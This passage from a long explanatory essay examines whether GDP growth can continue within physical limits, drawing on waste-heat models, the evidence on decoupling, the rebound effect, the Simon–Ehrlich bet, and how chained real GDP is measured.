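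The scenarios depend much more on the assumption about productivity. If the productivity of power rises by 1.2 percent a year for 1,300 years, each unit of energy will produce more than five million times as much GDP as it does now. In the scenarios where the limit never arrives, productivity must rise without end. This is true even when population falls. In the last row, population halves about every 130 years, but total GDP still grows by 1.2 percent a year on constant power.

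Past productivity growth is also weak evidence for this. Murphy points out that energy per dollar of output has fallen about as fast as appliances, lighting and vehicles have become more efficient. If efficiency produced most of the 1.2 percent, the trend must slow within a couple of centuries unless "everything else" takes over. If most of it came from people buying more services and better goods, the trend could last longer, but a 55-year average does not separate the two causes.

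### When the limit arrives in centuries or never

Abbot and Malani next asked where productivity growth comes from. They used a Cobb-Douglas function with exponents of 0.02 for power, 0.54 for other capital and 0.44 for labour, which they estimated from the records of 66 to 79 countries. Technical progress depends on how many workers there are to have ideas and on how hard new ideas are to find:

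growth of technology = constant × workers ÷ (level of technology)^β.

The larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find. One calculation estimated how much power the economy would need if output, the workforce and other capital kept growing at recent rates.

| β | When power use reaches the waste-heat limit |
|---|---|
| 2.5 (the median of estimates for different industries) | in less than 100 years |
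| 1.1 | in less than 200 years |
| 1.045 (roughly matches past progress) | in about 300 years |
| 1.0 | after more than 1,000 years |
| 0.9 | never |

The results vary so widely because the exponent on power is so small. If technical progress falls short by 0.1 percentage points a year, power has to make up the difference, and with an exponent of 0.02 that takes about 5 percentage points more growth in power use every year. In practice, if research slowed, output would grow more slowly, because firms would not keep adding electricity to hold it on its old path. The early dates in the table assume that growth is forced to continue, so they are not plausible forecasts. A result of "never" is no more reliable, since it assumes the Cobb-Douglas function still holds at productivity levels far outside the data.

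Abbot and Malani take "never" to mean "not for at least a thousand years" and say that limits exist. They succeed in showing that the date when growth would reach those limits is very uncertain.

In this model, the limit moves further away if the workforce shrinks enough, because the economy needs less power, but also if the workforce grows faster, because more people have more ideas. Population growth can't postpone the limit forever, though. A human body gives off about 100 watts of heat, and Abbot and Malani estimate that at 1 percent population growth, body heat alone would reach the limit in about 1,400 years. This assumes that people's food no longer comes from sunlight, since otherwise their body heat would not add to the heat Earth already gets from the sun. No technology will let a person live on a millionth of 100 watts, so each person needs a fixed minimum of energy, but nobody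 has shown that each dollar of GDP does.

The study also argues that economies can switch between resources. From the 1960s to the 2010s, land use per unit of power used fell by 1.83 percent a year, while aluminium use per unit rose by 2.25 percent a year. This is good evidence that economies can change which resources they use, but not that they can do without energy. Nitrogen use also grew faster than power use, and nitrogen fertiliser, which lets farmers grow more on the same land, takes a lot of energy to make.

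### Models that include the damage

In Abbot and Malani's models, waste heat does not affect the economy until it reaches the limit. In Curtis and Lugauer's model, waste heat does damage before then, because higher temperatures lower output and slow technical progress, which would otherwise be 1.9 percent a year. Heat-saving technology, which reduces the heat released per unit of output, improves by 0.4 percent a year, the gap between growth in output per person and growth in energy use from 1970 to 2022. The model holds population constant.

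As the planet warms, growth slows until output rises only as fast as heat-saving technology improves. At that point total waste heat stops rising and the temperature stabilizes. The economy stagnates if the technology does not improve, and waste heat does no damage if the technology improves faster than 1.9 percent a year.

In the main simulation, output per person is 0.7 percent lower in 2100 than it would be without the damage, 19 percent lower in 2200 and 98 percent lower in 2500. Even in 2500, people would be roughly 175 times as rich as we are, because without the damage they would be about 8,000 times as rich. The damage also starts far too early. Waste heat alone warms the simulated Earth by 1 to 2 °C by 2100, whereas Murphy's formula gives a few hundredths of a degree for the same growth in energy use. Curtis and Lugauer warn against reading the simulations as forecasts, partly because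 people would invest more in saving heat as the damage grew.

The mechanism does not depend on the dates. Once waste heat reaches its limit, output grows at the same rate as output per unit of heat. Curtis and Lugauer assume that heat-saving technology improves at a constant rate forever, so their model cannot show whether that improvement will ever stop.

Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, derive a ceiling on GDP. They take 7 °C above the pre-industrial temperature as the most warming that would still allow growth. Greenhouse gases might cause 2 or 5 °C of that, which leaves 5 or 2 °C for waste heat. Renewable energy is limited mainly by land, to between 200,000 and 1 million terawatt-hours a year, compared with total energy use of 162,000 terawatt-hours in 2017. To convert energy use into GDP, they fit a curve to world data from 1960 to 2015,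 in which GDP is proportional to energy use raised to the power 1.48.

| Scenario | Highest possible GDP (2017 = 1) | Years to reach it at 2 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Weak climate policy, no new energy source | 1.3 | 13 |
| Strong climate policy, no new energy source | 14 | 134 |
| Weak climate policy, abundant fusion or space solar power | 1,784 | 378 |
| Strong climate policy, abundant fusion or space solar power | 7,003 | 447 |

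With an exponent of 1.48, GDP per unit of energy grows as energy use grows, and stops growing when energy use does. In the last scenario, energy use reaches about 410 times its 2017 level and GDP per unit of energy about 17 times. The finite-system argument depends on a ceiling on resource productivity, and here that ceiling comes from the fitted curve, since the heat limit does not imply one. Hein and Rudelle accept that their limit would not hold if GDP could grow without more energy. They see no fundamental reason to rule this out, but found little evidence that it was happening worldwide.

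## How far output has separated from resource use so far

Hein and Rudelle found little sign that the world economy was growing without using more energy. Advocates of green growth expect this to change, while opponents expect that it won't, or won't in time. Both sides cite the record of decoupling, meaning output growing faster than resource use.

Decoupling is relative if resource use grows more slowly than output, and absolute if resource use falls while output grows. Suppose output grows by 3 percent a year. If resource productivity rises by 1 percent a year, resource use grows by about 2 percent a year and is about seven times as large after a century. If productivity rises by 4 percent a year, resource use falls by about 1 percent a year and is a little over a third of its starting level after a century.

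Absolute decoupling can still be too slow to meet an environmental target. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, so the warming it causes depends on total emissions over the years. If a country emits E tonnes this year and cuts its emissions by a constant share m every year, its total will be E ÷ m tonnes, by the same sum used to show that a finite stock can last forever. With cuts of 2 percent a year, the total equals 50 years of emissions at today's rate, and with cuts of 10 percent it equals ten years. Whether a cut is fast enough therefore depends on how much the country may still emit, which is partly a moral question about how to share out a world total.

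For *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use* (2020), Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues removed duplicates and irrelevant work from 11,609 references, leaving 835 studies published by June 2019. They excluded future scenarios and studies of single cities or industries, so the review covers only past changes in whole countries and the world.

### Territorial and footprint accounts

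A territorial account counts the resources used, or the gases emitted, inside a country's borders. A footprint account counts the resources used worldwide to produce everything the country consumes. Governments report their emissions to the United Nations on a territorial basis.

If a country closes its steelworks, imports the same amount of steel and retrains the steelworkers as accountants, its GDP may rise and its territorial emissions fall, but the coal is now burned abroad. Moving production abroad can distort figures for material use much more, because the usual national measure counts imports at their weight when they cross the border. A country that mines ore containing 1 percent copper records 100 tonnes of ore for every tonne of metal. If it closes the mine and imports the metal instead, it records one tonne.

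Researchers estimate footprints from tables of what each industry in each country buys from every other, which let them trace a purchase back to the mine or power station. Haberl and colleagues note that the emissions databases used for these estimates mostly leave out land clearing, so the estimated footprint of beef from newly cleared forest is too low.

Counting imports can change the result completely. An article by ecological economists in The Conversation cites a study of 186 countries by Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues. Rich countries seemed to have decoupled GDP from raw material use, but when the team included imports, it found "no improvements in resource productivity at all". Britain's territorial carbon dioxide emissions fell between 1992 and 2004, but emissions in its foreign supply chains rose by more. Ignoring trade can also make a country look worse than it is, as it did for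 Norway between 1980 and 2000. World totals avoid the problem because the world has no imports.

### The world record on materials, energy and carbon dioxide

The table gives yearly growth rates for the world. The materials and carbon dioxide figures come from Haberl and colleagues, and the power figures come from Abbot and Malani.

| Resource | Period | Growth of GDP | Growth of resource use or emissions |
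|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 1900–2005 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Power | 1965–2020 | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Carbon dioxide | 1960–2014 | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Carbon dioxide | 2000–2014 | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Output per unit of resource rose by about 1 percent a year over each of the three long periods, about a third of the rate needed to keep resource use constant. The world has therefore seen a century of relative decoupling, interrupted after 2000, when China was industrialising rapidly.

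Output has separated least from the use of materials. The world economy used almost the same weight of materials per dollar between 1970 and 2010, and after 2000 material use grew about as fast as GDP. *Rich countries use six times more resources* (2024), from the International Resource Panel, a scientific panel hosted by the UN Environment Programme, reports that extraction tripled in five decades and projects a further 60 percent rise by 2060. That is a little over 1 percent a year, so the forecast probably still includes some relative decoupling. According to Geographical (2024), the panel's figures rise from 30 billion tonnes in 1970 to 106 billion, and from 23 to 39 kilograms per person per day. Population roughly doubled, and use per person rose by 70 percent.

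Few countries have cut their material use for long while their economies grew. Haberl and colleagues found that absolute falls mostly came during recessions or very slow growth. One study found lasting falls in Germany, Britain and the Netherlands between 1970 and 2004, but it used territorial accounts, which leave out the materials used abroad to make imported goods. Japan's material use peaked in 1973, but almost half of the materials it used in 2005 were imported, so its footprint is probably much larger than the territorial figure.

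There is some evidence that material use levels off as countries get richer, as it does on the S-shaped curve in *The Limits to Growth*. Researchers found that steel, copper and cement use had stopped rising in several large economies. A country builds most of its roads, pipes and housing once, then mainly has to maintain them. But material use cannot fall to zero, because people eat and buildings wear out.

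Most studies find relative decoupling for primary energy, which is energy as found in nature, such as in coal, oil or sunlight, but little or none for the useful work obtained from it. Haberl and colleagues conclude that GDP can separate from primary energy largely to the extent that energy is converted into useful work more efficiently. Conversion has physical limits, as Furse's light bulb showed, so these gains must eventually stop. It remains unclear whether energy use drives GDP or GDP drives energy use, because statistical tests give different answers for different countries, periods and methods.

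Carbon dioxide differs from both because sunlight, wind and uranium can supply energy without emitting it. According to the Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range from a fall of 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent, so emissions may not fall at all. The main reason for caution about the projected fall is that oil emissions are down 1.9 percent, probably because of the energy shock from the conflict in Iran. A more durable change is that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of the growth in energy demand. They would have to meet all of that growth and replace some existing fossil fuel use for emissions to keep falling without such shocks.

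### Countries whose emissions fell while they grew

National emissions provide the best evidence of absolute decoupling. Haberl and colleagues describe a 2019 study, by Corinne Le Quéré and others, of 18 countries whose carbon dioxide emissions fell between 2005 and 2015 on both territorial and footprint accounts. The median fall was 2.4 percent a year. Almost half of it came from a smaller share of fossil fuels in energy use, and a little over a third from using less energy. Policies to promote renewable energy and efficiency helped, but so did slow economic growth of 1 to 2 percent a year.

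These countries are exceptions. In the decade to 2017, emissions in the typical higher-income country still rose by 0.4 percent for each 1 percent of GDP growth. In lower-income countries, emissions rose about as fast as GDP.

Vogel and Hickel (2023), in *Is green growth happening?*, asked whether countries that cut emissions while their economies grew were cutting them fast enough. They looked for countries whose GDP rose every year from 2013 to 2019 and whose footprint emissions showed a sustained fall. Only 11 of 36 high-income countries met both conditions, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Australia. Their emissions fell by 1.6 percent a year on average, and at the rates they achieved, they would take more than 220 years to cut emissions by 95 percent.

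Vogel and Hickel compared this with the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. They took the carbon dioxide that people could still emit from 2020 while keeping an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, and divided it among countries by population. To stay within their shares, the 11 countries would have needed to reach emissions cuts of 30 percent a year by 2025. On their existing paths, they would emit 27 times their shares.

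The gap is so large because the typical share equals only two or three years of current emissions, which hardly any policy could stay within. When emissions fall at a steady rate, their future total is current annual emissions divided by that rate (E ÷ m). At 1.6 percent a year, the total is about 62 years' worth of current emissions, or 27 times the typical share.

Britain's emissions per unit of GDP fell by 5.3 percent a year, but its total emissions fell by only 3.1 percent a year because the economy grew. To meet its share, it would have needed to cut emissions per unit of GDP by 17.4 percent a year by 2025 with continued growth, or by 16 percent without it. Giving up growth would have made the task only slightly easier, and it would still have been almost impossible.

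Growth makes much more difference when the target is looser. If emissions fall by 3.1 percent a year, Britain will emit about 32 years' worth of today's emissions in total. If GDP stayed constant and emissions per unit of GDP still fell by 5.3 percent a year, the total would be about 19 years' worth. Britain could then meet a target of 25 years' worth only without growth. This assumes that technology would improve as fast without growth, which is one of the main points in dispute.

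### The rebound effect

More efficient technology makes a service cheaper, so people buy more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. Suppose a new engine halves the fuel a car needs per kilometre, and drivers respond by driving 30 percent further. Fuel use falls to 0.5 × 1.3 = 65 percent of its old level. Drivers save 35 percent instead of the expected 50, so the rebound cancels 30 percent of the expected saving. Drivers may also spend the money they save on flights, which cancels more of the fuel saving.

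A gain in efficiency raises resource use if the rebound exceeds 100 percent. The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that this had happened with coal, because better steam engines made steam power worth using in many more places. Terry-Doyle and Barrett (2025), in *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model*, cite Jevons's paradox to argue against relying on decoupling.

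Because of rebound, a rise in resource productivity, q, tends to raise consumption per person, c, so the terms of the identity R = N × c ÷ q are not independent. One study in Haberl and colleagues' review attributes a quarter of Britain's GDP growth from 1971 to 2013 to better conversion of energy into useful work. If so, subtracting efficiency gains from a fixed growth rate overstates the energy they save, because the gains also raise growth.

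Governments can limit the rebound by taxing or capping resource use. A tax keeps the service from getting cheaper, and a cap limits the total. Consuming less has a rebound too, because a family that stops flying has money to spend on something else. Haberl and colleagues cite research suggesting that such effects can be significant.

Rebound gives little support to the argument that a finite system rules out endless growth, though critics of growth often use it to argue that efficiency cannot solve resource problems. If the rebound were exactly 100 percent, resource use would stay constant while consumption grew as fast as resource productivity, so consumption could grow without bound unless productivity had a ceiling.

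### Green growth and degrowth

Optimists point to countries that have already cut emissions. Vogel and Hickel quote a 2022 *Financial Times* article claiming that green growth "may take us to net zero all on its own". Barack Obama wrote near the end of his presidency that the US economy had grown by more than 10 percent while carbon dioxide from the energy sector had fallen by 9.5 percent. He thought this should end the argument that climate policy requires lower growth.

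Economists writing in *The Conversation* attribute much of this apparent decoupling to three illusions: countries replace one resource with another, grow their GDP through finance, or move dirty production abroad. Offshoring does cause an error in the accounts, which footprints correct. Calling substitution an illusion seems wrong. When cities replaced horses with other transport, their streets did become free of manure. Substitution solves the intended problem, but the economy still depends on some resources.

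The two camps also disagree about politics. According to Boston, supporters of green growth doubt that voters in rich countries will accept environmental reforms that require giving up higher living standards. They also expect growth to speed up the replacement of old technology. Most degrowth authors accept further growth in poor countries but want rich ones to use less energy and material, whatever happens to GDP. Haberl and colleagues list some of these authors' proposals, including shorter working hours, redistributive taxes and a halt to new coal plants and airports, but concede that such policies are hard to adopt because states depend on growth for tax revenue, jobs and political support.

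Terry-Doyle and Barrett tested whether an economy with interest-bearing debt could function without growth. They simulated households, firms and banks, and productivity grew by 2 percent a year in some runs and stayed flat in others. The economies without growth survived. They had lower unemployment than the growing ones and a larger share of income went to wages, but they also had higher inflation and more frequent, more severe crises. The model has no government, which might have softened the crises. It also has no environment, so its results bear only on the objection that an economy must grow or collapse.

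Degrowth also requires decoupling, because with unchanged technology, cutting emissions by 95 percent would mean cutting output by 95 percent, which nobody proposes. Vogel and Hickel therefore want faster technological change as well as lower demand. The practical dispute is about how much of the remaining cut should come from each, which depends on how fast technology changes over the next few decades. Optimists about those decades and degrowth authors can each consistently believe that resource productivity has a ceiling or that it has none.

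In a random sample of 125 papers from their collection, Haberl and colleagues found that 64 percent took a green-growth perspective and 3 percent a degrowth one. Many of the rest were only about how energy and GDP affect each other. Even papers that found no absolute decoupling commonly recommended green growth.

### What resource prices show

If resources are becoming scarcer, their prices should rise. In 1980 the American economist Julian Simon challenged anyone to bet on it, and Paul Ehrlich, John Holdren and the physicist John Harte accepted. They chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after allowing for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay it.

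World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper after adjusting for inflation. They had lost 58 percent of their value, so Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Simon argued that high prices make people look for new deposits and substitutes, and that more people means more minds to search for them.

The result depended a lot on when the bet began. Commodity prices were near the top of a boom, and the price of tin crashed in 1985 when an international agreement that had kept it high collapsed. In 2010, the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski re-ran the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. The investor Jeremy Grantham pointed out that Simon would also have lost if the original bet had run until 2011. These findings don't establish that prices rose steadily,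 since a price can rise in most decades and still end the century no higher if it crashes in the others.

Whether a resource has become more expensive depends on the measure as well as the period. In *Superabundance*, Tupy and Pooley measure how long people must work to buy a given amount of a resource. If copper rises by 1 percent a year after inflation and wages rise by 2 percent, copper is getting more expensive by Ehrlich's measure, the inflation-adjusted price, and cheaper by theirs. Their measure is the better guide to how well off people are, and Ehrlich's is closer to how hard copper is to get compared with other goods.

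Prices are a poor guide to the distant future on either measure. At an interest rate of 5 percent, ore that will sell for $100 in a century is worth only about 76 cents today, so even a shortage that was certain to come then would barely affect today's price. Prices also carry little information about sinks, because most polluters have never paid to use the air. In 1995, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on fifteen trends, including temperature and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, which has risen ever since. Simon declined, saying he wanted to bet on human welfare.

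### Arguing from the record to the future

Absolute decoupling has been rare, but as Haberl and colleagues say, that does not prove it is impossible. For most of the period they cover, fuel was cheap and emitting carbon dioxide was free, so firms had little reason to economise. Few countries had falling carbon footprints in 2000, but at least 18 did by 2015. The record is much better evidence that existing policies are too weak than of what stronger ones could achieve.

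Success so far doesn't prove that decoupling can last, either. Pueyo (2019), in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, models how the exergy needed to make a product falls. It falls as producers gain experience and also simply as time passes, but never below a floor set by physics. High taxes on resource use can bring absolute decoupling at first, but the effect fades if production keeps growing. After that, exergy use falls only if

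g × (1 − λ) + g × θ ÷ (1 − θ) < h,

where g is the growth rate of production, λ measures how much producers learn from experience, h is the yearly gain that comes with time, and θ is the share of current exergy use that no technology could avoid. The table assumes that h is 1 percent, an estimate that Pueyo takes from US data on costs. It also assumes, for illustration, that each doubling of all past production cuts the avoidable part by 20 percent.

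| Unavoidable share of current exergy use | Fastest growth of production without rising exergy use |
|---|---|
| close to zero | 1.5% a year |
| 10 percent | 1.3% a year |
| 50 percent | 0.6% a year |
| 90 percent | 0.1% a year |

An economy in this model could grow by 1 percent a year for decades while its exergy use fell, but exergy use could then rise again as the easy savings ran out. However, Pueyo assumes that each unit of output needs a fixed minimum of resources and keeps the mix of products constant, so the model gives no evidence that each unit of value needs such a minimum.

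Carbon dioxide emissions are the most likely to separate completely from economic output, but they are also the easiest case to misread. If emissions from energy reach zero, GDP per tonne emitted will have no upper limit, because the economy will not need to emit. That would show that people can replace one resource completely, but they would do so with wind turbines, solar panels and power lines, which take a lot of material to build, and they would still need energy.

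Worldwide data on material use cover more than a century. World economic output per tonne of material rose by a factor of about 2.7 between 1900 and 2005, which is consistent with either a distant limit on output per tonne or no limit.

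## How measured consumption can grow when physical quantities do not

Output per tonne of material is real GDP divided by a weight, which is easy to add up. Real GDP is harder to calculate because goods and services such as milk and haircuts have no common physical unit. Statisticians average the growth rates of all these goods and services and link the yearly averages into a long series. With this method, real GDP can rise without limit even if an economy makes the same number of equally heavy objects every year.

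### How statisticians build real GDP

The basic formula is

growth of real GDP = sum, over all goods, of (share of spending × growth of quantity).

*Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (Jones 2002) gives the example of an economy that makes only computers and oranges. People always spend half their income on each. The number of computers grows by 10 percent a year, and the number of oranges never changes. Real GDP therefore grows by 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 percent a year. Statisticians set real GDP equal to ordinary GDP in one reference year and multiply it by 1.05 for each year after that.

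The spending shares have to be up to date. Until the mid-1990s, American statisticians valued every year's output at the prices of one fixed year. In the example, this gives computers more and more weight as their number grows, so measured growth rises towards 10 percent and oranges almost vanish from the total, although people still spend half their income on them. Under the new method, called chaining, statisticians value each pair of neighbouring years at the prices of both, take the geometric mean of the two results, and multiply the yearly changes together. *Estimating Methods*, a handbook from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, describes the procedure. Jones reports that the US economy grew by 6.6 percent in 1998 under the old method and by just under 4 percent under the new one.

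The bureau calculates the "quantity" of a product by dividing spending on it by a price index that allows for changes in quality, because it usually knows how many dollars people spent but not how many units they bought. Suppose people spend $10 billion on laptops in each of two years, and the price of a laptop of a given quality halves. The measured quantity of laptops doubles, even if shops sold the same number of machines and each weighed the same.

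Chained figures for the components of GDP also don't sum to chained GDP. After about 47 years, real GDP in Jones's economy is ten times as large, while the orange harvest is unchanged. Real orange output divided by real GDP has fallen from 50 percent to 5 percent, but people still spend half their income on oranges. Jones warns that ratios like this are not true shares and could exceed 100 percent.

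### Murphy's price argument

Murphy uses almost the same calculation to argue that GDP must stop growing. He supposes that energy and material use have stopped growing at a point when half of the economy depends on them and the other half needs hardly any. If the whole economy keeps growing tenfold a century, the physical half's share falls to 5 percent after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. Food, energy and materials would then cost almost nothing compared with people's incomes.

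Murphy finds it absurd that the share of spending on things nobody can live without could keep shrinking, because one person could eventually afford to buy them all and raise the price. He concludes that the physical share must have a floor, and that the economy stops growing when the share reaches it. If the floor were 25 percent, the economy would stop at twice the size it had when physical growth ended.

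In the dialogue on Do the Math, energy costs about 10 percent of GDP, and the economist accepts that this share cannot fall below 1 percent. The physicist replies that if spending on the other 99 percent kept growing after that point, energy prices would have to rise in proportion, which would be inflation and not real growth.

### The economists' replies

Growth can continue despite such a floor. In Jones's economy the supply of oranges never grows and their share of spending never falls below half, yet real GDP grows by 5 percent a year. Oranges become more expensive relative to computers, but consumers get more computers and as many oranges as before. Murphy's physicist calls this kind of price rise inflation, but inflation raises all prices together and leaves people no better off. The Cobb-Douglas function works the same way, since spending on the resource is a constant share of output.

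But a constant share is a special case, in which the elasticity of substitution between physical goods and everything else is exactly one. The table shows what happens if physical goods start at half of spending and their quantity never increases, while the quantity of everything else rises tenfold.

| Elasticity of substitution | Physical goods' share of spending after the rise | Real GDP after the rise (start = 1) | Highest real GDP possible |
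|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 4.3 | no limit |
| 1 | 50% | 3.2 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 91% | 1.8 | 2 |

If substitution is poor, growth ends, as Murphy predicts. But it ends because necessities become so expensive that they take up nearly all spending, whereas his objection is to their becoming cheap.

Physical goods can become cheap relative to income even if their inflation-adjusted prices don't fall. If a household's real income grows from $100 to $1,000 over a century and it still spends $50 on physical goods, their share of its income falls from 50% to 5%. Well-off people already spend a much smaller share of their income on food than poor people do.

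On his blog, Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith ridicules the idea that one buyer could corner the supply of something vital. Air is vital, finite and free, yet nobody tries to buy it all. Anyone trying to corner a market would push up the price while buying and probably lose money when selling, which is why such schemes nearly always fail. Air is a poor comparison because it is free only because there is far more of it than anyone needs, while Murphy means a supply that people would like to increase. But Smith's point about cornering a market still holds. In Murphy's own scenario, buying all the physical goods after 200 years would cost half a percent of the world's income every year, even before the buying drove up the price.

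The dialogue's economist also imagines people living in virtual reality using little energy. The physicist answers that some would refuse, so energy use could not fall to an arbitrarily low level. Noah Smith points out that if 100 people refused, their living standards could stay the same while everyone else's rose, and the economy would still grow. He is right about growth, although each person would still need a minimum amount of energy.

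At the end of the dialogue, Murphy granted that life might keep improving at constant energy use and constant GDP, perhaps for thousands of years, though probably not by 2 percent a year. He called this "development", not growth. Noah Smith replies that this is what economists mean by growth, and the way statisticians calculate real GDP mostly supports him. If the same money buys a better dessert, the quality-adjusted price of dessert has fallen and its measured quantity has risen. Life can improve at constant real GDP only if statisticians miss the improvement or if it comes in something nobody sells, such as cleaner air.

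Noah Smith nevertheless expects growth to end eventually, because people will run out of wants. Economists usually assume that people always want more of something, but he thinks people may one day use technology to change their desires until they like the world as it is. In Marginal Revolution's *Dialogue between an economist and a physicist* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen agrees that extra energy eventually adds little to people's well-being, but expects growth to move on to things that need less energy. He adds that after several centuries of growth, the economy consists of very different things, not just more of what people have now.

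### Horii's steady stream of new goods

People may tire of every single good and still want new ones. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, built a theory of growth from this idea. The population is constant, and the same number of new goods arrives each year. Every good has the same life cycle. It starts out expensive, becomes cheaper or better compared with newer goods, and eventually attracts little spending. Neither the number of goods nor the quantity or quality of any one of them grows exponentially. Yet measured real GDP settles into growth at a constant percentage rate:

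growth rate = what buyers save from price falls over a good's life ÷ what they spend on it over its life.

For growth to continue, total spending on a good over its life has to be finite. If people kept spending heavily on ever older goods, each year's new goods would make up a shrinking share of the economy, and growth would fade to zero.

In one of Horii's examples, the economy produces only two goods at a time. Each period, someone invents a medicine for another infectious disease. A batch sells for 2 when the medicine is new and for 1 in the next period. By the period after that, the disease is gone and production stops.

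| Medicine | Batches made last period | Batches made this period | This period's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two periods old | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One period old | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New | 0 | 1 | 2 |

At this period's prices, last period's output was worth 1 + 1 = 2 and this period's is worth 1 + 2 = 3, so real GDP has grown by 50 percent. It grows by the same percentage in every later period. After ten periods real GDP is about 58 times as high as at the start, although the economy still makes two batches of medicine.

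The 50 percent depends partly on the method. Horii's formula gives 100 percent for this example if he starts from the earlier period's prices and measures inflation using only goods on sale in both periods. The gap between the methods disappears as the periods get shorter, and the rate stays constant forever with either method. People do benefit from the growth in this example, since more and more diseases have disappeared.

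Horii's full model adds researchers who invent the goods and workers who get better at making them. In his numerical example, productivity in making a new good grows by 4 percent a year at first and by 2.9 percent a year after a century, and its growth keeps slowing. Yet real GDP grows by 2 percent a year indefinitely. Horii does not assume the exactly balanced returns that the standard models of research-driven growth need, because he sees no evidence for them.

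### What the model leaves out

In the model, workers make every good from labour alone, without materials, energy or land. The model therefore cannot show by itself that such growth is possible with finite resources.

Suppose a batch of medicine always contains one kilogram of material. The economy in the two-good example then uses two kilograms every period, while its real GDP per kilogram rises by half every period without limit. A fixed minimum of material per object therefore does not imply a fixed minimum per dollar of real GDP. This is a serious problem for the finite-system argument, which needs a minimum per dollar, because physics supports only the minimum per object.

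The result depends on people giving up old goods. In another of Horii's examples, the medicines stay useful and become free after two periods, and people keep using three batches of each. Real GDP grows by 300 percent a period, but production also rises by three batches a period. If each batch weighed a kilogram, material use would grow without bound, and no regenerative flow could supply it forever.

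The full model is closer to this second case. People keep buying every old good, and with Horii's values the quantity of each rises about fifteenfold in its first century. These quantities are adjusted for quality, so the rise could come from better goods as well as more of them.

Resource use stays bounded only if the resources that go into goods of all ages add up to a finite total. This would happen if new goods needed no more resources than earlier ones did when they were new, and if the resources in each unit fell at least as fast as its price. Total spending is constant in the model's units, so total resource use could then never exceed a fixed amount. In the full model, prices fall as fast as workers' productivity rises, so makers would have to save materials as fast as they save labour. Conservation of mass eventually makes this impossible for a physical good of unchanging quality,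 so people would have to stop buying the good, or later gains would have to come from quality.

This is enough for consumption to keep growing when it relies on a renewable flow of resources, but a finite stock would still run out unless people recycled almost perfectly or cut total use towards zero.

### When real GDP and welfare part ways

Horii also asks how much extra money people would need if they could buy only the old goods at the old prices but were to be as well off as they will be later. In the full model this sum grows faster than real GDP, so real GDP understates the gain from new goods. With the values above, in less than 200 years no amount of money would be enough.

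Real GDP growth can also overstate growth in enjoyment. If people abandon old goods only because fashions change, their enjoyment can stay flat while real GDP grows as before. Horii notes that advertising can raise measured growth by drawing people to newer goods whose appeal is an illusion.

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, explains why measured consumption can grow when physical quantities do not. Preferences are homothetic if a person with twice the income buys exactly twice as much of everything. If everybody has the same homothetic preferences, real GDP rises and falls with people's well-being and depends only on what they consume today. If the list of goods is also fixed and the quality-adjusted quantity of each has a ceiling, real GDP has a ceiling too. But actual preferences are not homothetic, because people spend a smaller share of their income on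 basic food as they get richer.

In Trammell's main example, an economy at first produces only food, and output grows by 5 percent a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, whose number eventually grows by only 1 percent a year. People can get only limited enjoyment from either good, however much of it they have. As food becomes plentiful, they spend more and more of their income on music, and real GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent. People have as much food as they would have had without quartets, plus the music, yet real GDP eventually falls behind what it would have been, by a factor that keeps growing.

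If the quartets then disappear, real GDP falls further. People have the same food as in the world that never had music, but real GDP is lower. Real GDP therefore depends on an economy's history as well as its current state.

This is an extreme version of Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of spending to shift towards services whose productivity grows slowly. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2019) recommend the official method in *Quantity Measurement, Balanced Growth, and Welfare in Multi–Sector Growth Models*, partly because it captures the resulting slowdown. They also find that the index often measures changes in welfare, so the split that Trammell describes depends on people's preferences.

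The path can also push real GDP up. Suppose that c units of food or music give c ÷ (1 + c) units of enjoyment, which is a simple case of Trammell's formula, and that quantities change gradually. The economy starts with one unit of food and no music and goes through these steps:

| Step | Real GDP is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Food rises from 1 unit to 4 | 4.0 |
| Music rises from 0 units to 1 | 5.1 |
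| Food falls from 4 units to 1 | 0.53 |
| Music falls from 1 unit to 0 | 0.29 |

At the end, people have what they had at the start, but real GDP is 3.1 times as high. The rise in food counts in full because people are spending all their income on food when it happens, and the later fall counts for less because they are then spending part of it on music. After ten rounds, real GDP would be about 85,000 times its starting level. No country develops like this, but the example shows that chained real GDP can grow without bound while the quantity of every good stays within a fixed range and people end each round no better off.

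Trammell accepts that richer countries are nearly always better places to live, and that real GDP and prosperity have risen together over the long run. He doubts only that, of two futures, the one with faster GDP growth is usually better. For example, researchers who spread their effort over more goods may improve each one more slowly, so a world with more variety could be both happier and slower-growing. He is mainly concerned with forecasts for a world where robots do all the work. He guesses that growth there could peak at anywhere from ten to a trillion times today's rate, a range that covers only the middle half of the possibilities he considers. He gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or historical artefacts, permanently holds growth back first. Banning beach rentals could remove that limit and speed up measured growth, but people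 would be worse off.

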